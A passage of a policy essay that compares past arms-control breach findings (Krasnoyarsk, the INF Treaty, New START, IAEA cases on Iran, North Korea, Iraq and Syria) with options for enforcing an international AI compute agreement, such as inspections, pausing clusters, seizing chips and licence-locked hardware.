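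Wallop's argument is strongest on lawful threats and weaker on disputed evidence. He accused geophysicists of changing how they estimated Soviet nuclear tests because the old method gave unwelcome answers, but the joint measurements of 1988 supported a larger correction. Five years after the article, he sent Reagan the twenty senators' letter demanding that the president declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach. Wallop may have seen the declaration as a way out of a treaty he disliked. But a sentence in that treaty about where radars could stand let the United States make a precise demand, which the Soviets eventually met.

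### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty prohibited ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained publicly how Russia had developed one. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile with a prohibited range that could be fired from a mobile launcher on land.

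Russia had begun testing the missile by about 2008, and American officials were concerned about its compliance by the end of 2011. They raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and published a finding that Russia had violated the treaty in July 2014. The Obama administration wanted to bring Russia back into compliance and keep the treaty, which it considered good for European security. It didn't publicly identify the missile, and Russia complained that the charge was too vague to answer. Republicans in Congress thought the administration was doing far too little.

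Russia had deployed the missile by early 2017. That December the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in the programme and began research on an American equivalent. The treaty permitted research as long as the United States didn't build or flight-test the weapon.

On 20 October 2018 Trump said the United States would leave the treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did not declare Russia in material breach until 4 December, when he gave it 60 days to comply. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia announced its own suspension. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Trump had also mentioned China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it prohibited, so Russia's breach wasn't his only reason for leaving.

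Moscow denied the breach throughout. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign officials what it said was the missile's launch tube and gave the range as 480 kilometres. American officials replied that nobody could judge a missile's range from a display. Russia also claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Washington denied this. Sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States tested a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. Russia said the test confirmed its complaint, while the Pentagon said the Romanian launchers had a different configuration.

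Critics such as Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, thought the withdrawal gave Moscow what it wanted, because Russia could now deploy these missiles without legal limit and the United States would get much of the blame for ending the treaty. They were probably partly right, since Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that the treaty restricted Russia while its neighbours were free to build such weapons. But Russia had already deployed the missile, and by 2019 the treaty was restricting the United States more than Russia. Moscow then promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles in new regions. NATO didn't find the promise credible, and Moscow dropped it in August 2025.

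### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and gave them the right to inspect each other's bases. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States later tried to resume them, but Russia refused on 8 August 2022, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. In November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission.

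On 31 January 2023, less than six months after the refusal, the State Department found Russia in non-compliance on inspections and on the commission. The evidence was simple because Russia had refused openly. The department didn't accuse Russia of significantly exceeding the limits, but it warned that without inspections it would become less certain about the number of warheads.

Putin announced three weeks later that Russia was suspending the treaty. He linked the decision to the war in Ukraine, accusing the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and helping Ukraine attack bases for Russian nuclear bombers. Russia had also already objected to the United States no longer counting about a hundred launchers and bombers it had converted, saying it couldn't confirm that the changes were permanent. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid. Russia promised to stay within the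 treaty's limits until it expired.

In March 2023 the United States stopped sending Russia twice-yearly figures on US nuclear forces. On 1 June it stopped most other notifications about the location and status of its missiles and bombers, withheld data from missile tests and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. American officials described these steps as lawful, reversible countermeasures and said they had told Russia in advance. The United States kept to the warhead limit and still gave notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. It had good reason to be careful, since both sides could add warheads to existing missiles and neither would gain from a race to do so.

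The countermeasures didn't bring Russia back into compliance. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but it had no inspectors in Russia to check. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the Trump administration has since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

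### What followed each finding

| Dispute | First sign of the breach | American finding | Main response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | January 1984, after 6 months | No new strategic arms treaty until the radar was gone | Soviets began dismantling it by May 1990; treaty survived |
| SS-25 missile and SALT II | February 1983 | January 1984, after 11 months | United States exceeded the limits in November 1986 | Soviets kept the missile |
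| 9M729 missile and INF Treaty | By late 2011 | July 2014, after about two and a half years | Export restrictions in 2017; withdrawal in 2019 | Russia kept the missile; treaty ended |
| New START inspections | August 2022 | January 2023, after less than 6 months | Withheld data and notifications from March 2023; kept the limits | Inspections never resumed; treaty expired in February 2026 |

The table shows no fixed link between a finding and a response. In the Krasnoyarsk case, officials avoided the term "material breach" largely because almost none of them wanted to leave the ABM Treaty. In the 9M729 case, Pompeo used the term after Trump had said he was leaving the INF Treaty. In both cases, the choice of response seems to have shaped the legal language more than the reverse. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and minutes from the Trump administration might complicate this reading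 of the second.

Arms control continued after these breaches. Roberts notes that the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures in the four decades after Iklé's article, despite repeated Soviet cheating.

These cases don't establish which response works best. Only the radar came down, but it was also the easiest breach to see and to reverse, and Gorbachev wanted a treaty that the United States could withhold. Nobody can know whether declaring a material breach in 1988 would have brought the radar down sooner or made Moscow more stubborn. These disputes are also famous, and a breach that diplomats quietly corrected in the Standing Consultative Commission would be much less likely to appear in this table.

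The two governments also had years to argue. Each had thousands of warheads, so one radar or a new type of missile was unlikely to leave either of them defenceless. A would have much less time if B's secret training run was due to finish within weeks.

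## What happened when an international body made the finding?

The United States judged Moscow's conduct and chose its response itself, but an international body that makes a finding usually has to ask someone else to act on it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA can inspect and report but has to leave sanctions and force to the UN Security Council. The Council needs nine of its 15 votes to act, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision.

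Roberts calls the Council the "court of last resort" for several arms control treaties. He also recalls that Iklé expected international organisations to help sustain the will to punish violators, and expected violators to exploit those organisations' weaknesses.

### Iran and South Korea, 2003–2006

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that fuels both reactors and bombs. Building the plant in secret was not itself a breach, because Iran's safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check its nuclear material, at the time required design details only 180 days before any material arrived. B's idle chips would be in a similar position.

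Inspectors also found breaches in Iran. In November 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that the country had secretly imported uranium, enriched small amounts of it and separated a little plutonium. Iran had hidden parts of this work for up to 18 years.

The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, and the United States wanted it to do so. But Britain, France and Germany (the E3) had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and they feared that a referral would end the suspension. On 26 November 2003 the Board deplored Iran's "failures and breaches" but avoided the word "non-compliance".

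Iran partly broke the suspension in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. It cited the breaches that ElBaradei had reported in November 2003. The Board had known the facts for 22 months and acted only when the Europeans' bargain was failing. It waited until 4 February 2006 to report Iran to the Council, which imposed its first sanctions that December.

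South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made only about 200 milligrams, but some of it was 77 per cent enriched, closer to weapons grade (about 90 per cent) than anything Iran was then known to have made. Inspectors also confirmed that South Korean scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s. ElBaradei called the failure to report this work a matter of serious concern. On 26 November 2004 the Board's chair repeated that concern in a summary of the discussion, but the Board passed no resolution.

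There were good technical reasons to treat the two countries differently. Iran was building an industrial plant, while South Korea had run laboratory experiments that inspectors believed were over. The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, and South Korea had separated less than a ten-thousandth of that. South Korea also disclosed its own laser work, though only after accepting stronger inspections that made discovery likely. It had earlier refused requests to visit the laboratory. Iran's work was exposed by others, and Iran then changed its account several times.

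These differences justified a milder response, but they don't show that South Korea complied. Enriching uranium without reporting it breaks a safeguards agreement, whatever the quantity.

South Korea was also an American ally, and a referral would have been awkward while both countries were pressing North Korea to disarm. The Board did have a gentler option, which it had used with Libya in March 2004. It found Libya, which had just given up a secret weapons programme, in non-compliance, but reported the case to the Council for information only and praised Libya's cooperation. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections at the time, later criticised the Board for setting a bad precedent by not finding South Korea in non-compliance.

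The Board reached two different conclusions about Iran from the same facts, so the expected consequences of a finding clearly affected its timing. The South Korean case is weaker evidence of this influence, since the technical and political reasons supported the same decision.

### The finding of June 2025

Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran then gradually abandoned the limits. Meanwhile, the IAEA was investigating traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared.

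On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board blamed Iran for failing since 2019 to explain material from a secret programme that had run until the early 2000s, and for cleaning up sites before inspectors could examine them. It found that the IAEA couldn't verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, which is a much weaker claim than that Iran was building a weapon. The Board also supported talks between Iran and the United States, and postponed its report to the Security Council.

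Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Its strikes lasted until 24 June, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June, according to the IAEA report published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

The finding probably did not cause Israel's attack. UN Geneva's account of the vote already mentioned an impending Israeli attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and first planned to attack in April. President Trump pointed out that his 60-day deadline for a nuclear deal had just expired. The finding also mainly concerned old material, which gave Israel little reason to attack that week.

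The finding may still have helped the attackers defend the attack. Iranian media, translated in Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, claim that the attackers used the IAEA's warnings as a pretext. The source is partisan, but the claim could be true even if the finding didn't cause the attack.

The finding had a more direct effect on Iran, whose atomic energy body reportedly responded by announcing a new enrichment plant. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), the plant is at Isfahan and inspectors have never visited it.

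The attacks left the IAEA knowing less than before. It withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived, although the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

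### How snapback restored the sanctions

The negotiators of the 2015 deal had expected that Russia or China might one day protect Iran with a veto. In Resolution 2231, the Council therefore agreed to a procedure, called "snapback", that reversed the effect of the veto:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that it believes another has committed "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
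2. The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the old sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so, according to NUFDI's *E3 Prepared to Trigger Snapback by End of August*, from an advocacy group opposed to the Iranian government.
3. If the Council doesn't adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return when the 30 days are over.

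The Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto restores the sanctions. Russia and China couldn't keep the relief in place alone, because that required nine votes and no veto from the other three permanent members.

The right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. In a letter of 8 August, the E3 (2025) gave Iran until the end of the month to reach a diplomatic solution or accept an extension of the deadline. They wanted Iran to cooperate with the IAEA again, account for its enriched uranium and resume serious negotiations. On 28 August they notified the Council. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections could resume, but the E3 considered this too little.

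On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to keep sanctions on Iran lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution therefore failed without a veto. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency that month, abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension to allow more diplomacy, but it failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York (28 September in London).

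The E3 did not need the IAEA's finding to trigger snapback. The resolution required only that a participant believe there was significant non-performance of the 2015 deal, and the finding concerned Iran's separate safeguards agreement. The IAEA's reports did help the E3's case by showing that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits.

Iran replied that the E3 had no standing to use the procedure because they hadn't kept their own side of the deal, and said Russia and China agreed. China blamed the United States for leaving the deal and depriving Iran of the promised economic benefits. Russia's representative went further, saying "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. In Russia's view, Resolution 2231 simply expired in October, along with the Council's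 right to discuss the matter.

Britain, France and Germany answered that they had followed the resolution "to the letter" (E3 2025). They had a stronger case than the United States in 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal and 13 of the Council's 15 members objected. The three countries were still participants, and the resolution didn't require a participant to have met all its own commitments. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored. But Russia and China are among the countries whose trade matters most to Iran, so their refusal to recognise the sanctions makes the sanctions less effective, whether or not the refusal is legally justified.

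### From finding to referral, 2025–2026

The restored sanctions also needed people to monitor them. The Council's sanctions committee has no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National (2026). In June 2026, Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions in the meantime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft on monitoring the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Snapback had restored the sanctions without being blocked by a veto, but each new decision could still be vetoed.

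The IAEA Board, meanwhile, deferred its report in June and September 2025, made no referral in November, and deferred again in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran another chance. The United States and the E3 described these delays in the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), and conceded that waiting had produced no improvement and that the Statute had required the report all along.

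One of the Board's milder steps may have made matters worse. On 20 November 2025 it passed a resolution asking Iran for information about its uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. Davenport (2025) writes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the resolution prompted the cancellation.

The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, 454 days after its 2025 finding. In 2005 and 2006, the same step took 133 days. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but the Board's resolution that month, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only recalled the 2025 finding.

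| Date | Body | For–against–abstaining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA Board | 19–3–11 | Found Iran in non-compliance; postponed the report |
| 19 September 2025 | Security Council | 4–9–2 | Declined to keep sanctions lifted |
| 26 September 2025 | Security Council | 4–9–2 | Rejected a six-month extension |
| 10 June 2026 | IAEA Board | 21–3–10 | Recalled the finding; postponed the report again |
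| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board | 23–3–8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
| 17 September 2026 | Security Council | 11–2–2 | Failed to approve sanctions monitoring because of two vetoes |
| 27 October 2026 | Security Council | 11–2–2 | Agreed to hold a meeting on Iran |

The last two votes had the same tally but different outcomes because permanent members can't veto a procedural decision, such as whether to hold a meeting. The Council could therefore discuss Iran but do little else. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the referral imposed no new sanctions.

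By then Iran was in a second war, which began with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. Its ambassador to the IAEA argued that inspections were impossible while the fighting continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is a serious argument against inspecting damaged sites that might be bombed again. But at the October meeting the IAEA's current director general, Rafael Grossi, said Iran was also withholding access to facilities nobody had attacked, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The one exception was the Bushehr power station.

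On 13 November the IAEA reported that it still couldn't verify Iran's uranium stocks. Five days later Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back. Iran, Russia and China told the Board that full inspections would have to wait for an end to the attacks and credible assurances that they wouldn't resume. American and Iranian forces were still exchanging strikes that week.

### North Korea's bargain

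In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory samples suggested that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to inspect two sites that appeared to hold waste from the separation, and in March 1993 North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On 1 April, less than three weeks after the announcement, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining. In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The United States prepared to seek sanctions and considered bombing the site, until former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and reopened negotiations.

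Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, it was to get two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The finding thus led to a bargain that left the breach unresolved for years, because North Korea didn't have to clear up the original discrepancy until much of the reactor project was complete.

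Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator, thought sanctions had been instrumental in influencing North Korea's leaders. The Council had not imposed any, so presumably it was the threat of sanctions that influenced them. The bargain collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. But the bargain still achieved more than the finding had alone, because North Korea produced no plutonium at the frozen site for eight years.

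### Iraq and the words "material breach"

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and they left in 1998.

On 8 November 2002 all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for Resolution 1441. They decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its duty to disarm, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply, and warned of "serious consequences". Under the resolution, false statements combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further material breach, which the Council would then assess.

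The members had agreed on this wording but disagreed about what it authorised. France, Russia and China declared the same day that the resolution excluded any automatic use of force. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said it contained no "hidden triggers" but also didn't stop any country from enforcing earlier resolutions.

Britain later argued that a material breach of the ceasefire terms revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force to free Kuwait, which the ceasefire had suspended. Opponents replied that only the Council could revive that authority, and that it had promised to meet again to consider the situation. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, privately advised on 7 March 2003 that a second resolution would be the safest course, though he thought there was a reasonable case without one. Ten days later he published a short opinion that left out his doubts. By then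 the United States, Britain and Spain had abandoned their draft of a second resolution, and the invasion began on 20 March.

Inspectors had been back in Iraq since November. Their head, Hans Blix, told the Council in March that they needed months to finish, and ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. In 2004 American-led searchers concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. They found some old chemical shells but no stockpile.

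The finding of material breach was still correct, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors and failed to account for its old weapons. The error was to treat gaps in the records as proof of hidden stocks. Similarly, if B couldn't account for 2,000 chips, it might have breached a duty to keep records, but it might have scrapped the chips rather than hidden them.

The decision for war also seems to have come before the finding. In July 2002 the head of British foreign intelligence returned from talks in Washington and told ministers that military action now seemed inevitable. He added that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy", according to the leaked minutes.

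### Syria's findings and vetoes

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Under the threat of American strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Security Council decided to impose measures if Syria failed to comply, but those measures would require another vote.

Investigators from the OPCW and the UN concluded in August 2016 that Syrian government forces had used chlorine as a weapon. Russia and China vetoed sanctions on 28 February 2017. Later that year, further Russian vetoes ended the investigators' mandate.

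The United States twice used force against Syria before any international finding. On 7 April 2017, three days after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, it fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airbase. The joint investigators blamed the Syrian government more than six months later. On 14 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France struck Syria over an attack in Douma as OPCW inspectors were arriving to investigate. The OPCW named the Syrian air force as responsible in January 2023.

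In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria without waiting for inspectors. The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building had very likely been a secret reactor. The following month, its Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

Members of the OPCW eventually acted without the UN Security Council. In June 2018 they gave the organisation's staff the power to identify who had carried out an attack, and on 21 April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first such suspension in the organisation's history. The penalty was mild and came years after the first confirmed attacks, but no permanent member could veto it.

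### Findings and decisions to act

Findings led to little or no action when a permanent member protected the accused state, as Russia did for Syria and as Russia and China now do for Iran. But in 2006 Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran, so the same kind of finding was useful when the great powers already agreed on what to do. The current MIRI draft would make the problem worse, because the American and Chinese vetoes cover the finding as well as the response. A government that opposed the likely response would have a strong reason to block the finding.

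States also acted without waiting for a finding, partly because findings were slow. In the 454 days between the Board's finding against Iran and its report to the Council, B's cluster could perform almost 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the body that policed a compute agreement took that long, A would probably act on its own intelligence. But a government that acts early can't know whether investigators will later support its accusation, as they did over Khan Shaykhun, Douma and the Syrian reactor, or find it wrong, as they did over Iraq.

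Governments also used a finding against Iraq to justify action they already wanted. The 2025 finding against Iran was at most a minor case of this. An international body can't control who cites its conclusions, but it can state exactly what it has established, as the IAEA Board did when it reported that it couldn't rule out diversion. The drafters of a compute agreement could also avoid a dispute like the one over Resolution 1441 by stating whether a finding authorises any response, and who must vote before a response begins.

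## What could states do about a breach of a compute agreement, short of force?

Most research on AI verification stops at the point where someone has found a breach. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, go a little further. In an appendix to this RAND working paper, they list five increasingly severe steps for a state with ambiguous evidence against another:

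1. Ask for clarification.
2. Investigate the particular site, company or employees under suspicion.
3. Use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows.
4. Demand that the other state switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

The fifth step deals with a state that commits a series of small breaches, none of them provable, which add up to a serious one. Suppose B gains one unit from each small breach and would lose three units from the full penalty. If A punishes only what it can prove, B gains a unit every time. If A instead imposes half the penalty for every suspicious incident, B has a net loss of half a unit each time and a reason to stop.

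In the earlier example, though, about 47 of 92 alarms were false, so A would impose just over half of its partial penalties on countries that had done nothing wrong. Any of those penalties that broke A's own obligations would be unlawful. With evidence this weak, A needs responses that do little harm to an innocent country. Once A has confirmed a breach, it also needs responses that are not on the list, because it has to deal with B's chips and any model B has trained.

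### Private questions and public accusations

State A can privately question State B within hours, without anyone's permission, and can drop the matter if the answer is convincing. The main drawback is that asking warns B, whose engineers could copy a half-trained model to another site before anyone arrives. A could reveal less by asking about every large electricity user in a region instead of naming the suspected building.

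A could also ask B to preserve its records. Without revealing the contents of its logs, B could send A a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the logs later. The hash wouldn't help if B had falsified the logs from the start.

A public accusation is just as quick but much harder to take back. B's leaders may refuse to back down publicly, and if the accusation proves false, other governments will be slower to believe A next time. But an accusation may also reach people in B who know something about the breach. Baker and colleagues point out that an undeclared cluster involves construction crews, maintenance workers, suppliers and finance staff as well as AI engineers. Some of them may not have known that the site was illegal.

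A could offer whistleblowers asylum or money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for tips about financial fraud, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can confirm the allegation independently. They accept that a determined government might still hide a breach from most workers and choose loyal people for the jobs that require knowing about it.

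### More inspection, and what it gives away

A focused investigation uses the ordinary checks more intensively. At B's declared sites, inspectors could interview more staff, examine more randomly chosen chips and rerun more of the declared work. The IAEA often responds to unclear results by recounting a plant's whole stock of nuclear material, which is slow and expensive. The inspected state bears part of the cost, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

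If that doesn't settle the matter, the checks could reveal more. An automated check might normally report only "compliant" or "not compliant", a single bit of information. A report of a few kilobytes could explain an anomaly but might also leak a valuable algorithm, and a terabyte could contain an entire model. Inspectors could go further and read B's code, which would leave B with few secrets.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is rare. A state has to give enough access to show that it is complying, but that access may also reveal to a rival where it is vulnerable in a later crisis or war. In Daley's account of their argument, the problem is worst when outside monitoring isn't enough and permitted and prohibited work happen in the same building. He also cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are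 fixed and easy to recognise from a distance, with a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Data centres fall somewhere in between. While checking the size of one training run, inspectors might learn how quickly state B can bring chips into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for military work. State A could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

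B might therefore refuse extra inspections even if it had done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues mention that the parties could agree to presume that a state is hiding a breach if it won't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that this presumption would sometimes be wrong. A could infer more from a refusal if it had first offered B an equally intrusive visit to one of A's own sites.

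Daley expects the trade-off to reinforce itself, as B restricts what inspectors can see, A becomes less certain, and hardliners in A demand still more access. He recommends monitoring channels that reveal only whether B has complied, but says it is conjecture whether anyone can build channels that withstand a hostile state. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, described one version in which a trusted AI system would examine B's secrets and answer a narrow question, and the parties would then wipe its memory. The parties would first have to agree on an AI system that both could trust.

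AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about human auditors. It argues that they could easily spot forbidden training, because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log the jobs they run. That seems plausible for a known laboratory that lets auditors in. But auditing would not help A with a building whose operator it can't identify.

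### Pausing the cluster

B could switch off the suspect cluster while inspectors investigated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Inspectors would need electricity meters and cameras to confirm that the chips stayed off, and would have to look for hidden cables and backup generators.

A pause can start within hours of B's agreement, and B can reverse it by turning the power back on. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so an innocent B could later resume from the last copy and lose only time. But a guilty B could continue training from the same copy somewhere else.

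The cost depends on how many chips B has to switch off. At $2 an hour for each H100, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, idling 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day, and idling a million would cost $48 million. Pausing every declared cluster in B would therefore be an extreme demand, and it still wouldn't show that B had no undeclared clusters.

States may be able to pause B's training without stopping all its computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions in text but couldn't efficiently work together on a large training run. This would require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need access to the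 building but not to B's code. B could keep its customers, so it might be more willing to agree.

B has to agree to the cluster being disconnected, unless the cluster is abroad. If B's company had rented the chips in C, C's government could order the data centre to disconnect them.

### Taking the chips away

A pause relies on inspectors staying at the site. For a longer period, B could let the inspectors seal the chips in guarded storage, or it could give the chips to a custodian that both sides trust. Sealing is easy to reverse, unlike destroying the chips. Replacing 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million at the 2025 price in Scher and colleagues' draft, so surrendering them would also be a substantial penalty.

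Inspectors can check the serial numbers of the chips they receive, but not whether those are all the chips B has. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. B might surrender the cluster A found and keep a second one. A should therefore ask for purchase and shipping records along with the chips.

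### Deleting the model

If B has already trained a forbidden model, taking the chips away doesn't remove it. Barnett, who works at MIRI with most of the draft's other designers, calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Ordinary training leaves copies of the model on many chips, and developers save more copies as training progresses.

Tamper-proof logs of every authorised copy wouldn't solve the problem either. Someone with physical access to the hardware might reconstruct the model from side channels, such as the power a chip draws or the radio signals it emits. Barnett points out that a developer would find this much easier than an outside thief, because the chips are in its own building.

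*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem with deleting individual pieces of training data from a model. Its method produces a record of the deletion that others can check, but the record doesn't show that the data are gone from backups, caches and earlier saved versions. Likewise, B could prove to A that it had erased one copy, but A still wouldn't know whether other copies remained.

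Barnett recommends monitoring what a developer runs after it creates a dangerous model, and watching for attempts to move the model elsewhere. This may come too late if someone has already taken a copy. It is still useful for A to ask B to delete the model. If B agrees, any later use would break a second, very specific promise, and a former employee could report it. But A should plan as if B still has the model.

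A could also ask to test the model, to learn at least how worried it should be. Scher and Thiergart describe running such tests inside a protected part of a chip, where neither side can see the other's secrets, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough if one party is a capable state. B might also supply a weaker model for the test.

### Chips that need a rival's permission

Some researchers propose letting each side shut off the other's chips. Finke describes a scenario in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four included "kill-switches" and three included chips that require a renewable licence.

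Daniel Kokotajlo explains one version in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, has proposed Plan A, a deal under which the United States and China would slow AI research and open it to outsiders while continuing to build data centres. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States.

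One way to build this is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would hold a number that lets it recognise A's digital signature but not forge one. A would regularly send B's chips a signed licence to run for a certain time. When the licence ran out, the processor would stop the chip unless a new one had arrived. (Whether a finding of breach should stop the chips automatically is a separate question.)

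The length of the licence determines how quickly A can act. If each licence lasted a day, B's 10,000 H100-equivalents could do at most about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP after A's last approval, just under the MIRI draft's limit. With weekly licences they could do 6 × 10²⁴, six times the limit.

The hardware has to resist tampering by an owner who controls the building and has plenty of time. Scher and Thiergart describe a design called FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), in which the chip and its secure processor could share an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Both sides would also have to be sure that nobody had built a secret bypass into the lock. Kokotajlo accepts that governments might distrust the system for this reason. Baker and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved, that of checking whether a finished chip matches its published design.

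Progress has been slow. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which they don't seem to have done. The Institute for Progress's 2026 report found that most of the promising verification technologies still had no working prototype and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide worked on them. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the systems it needs don't exist yet.

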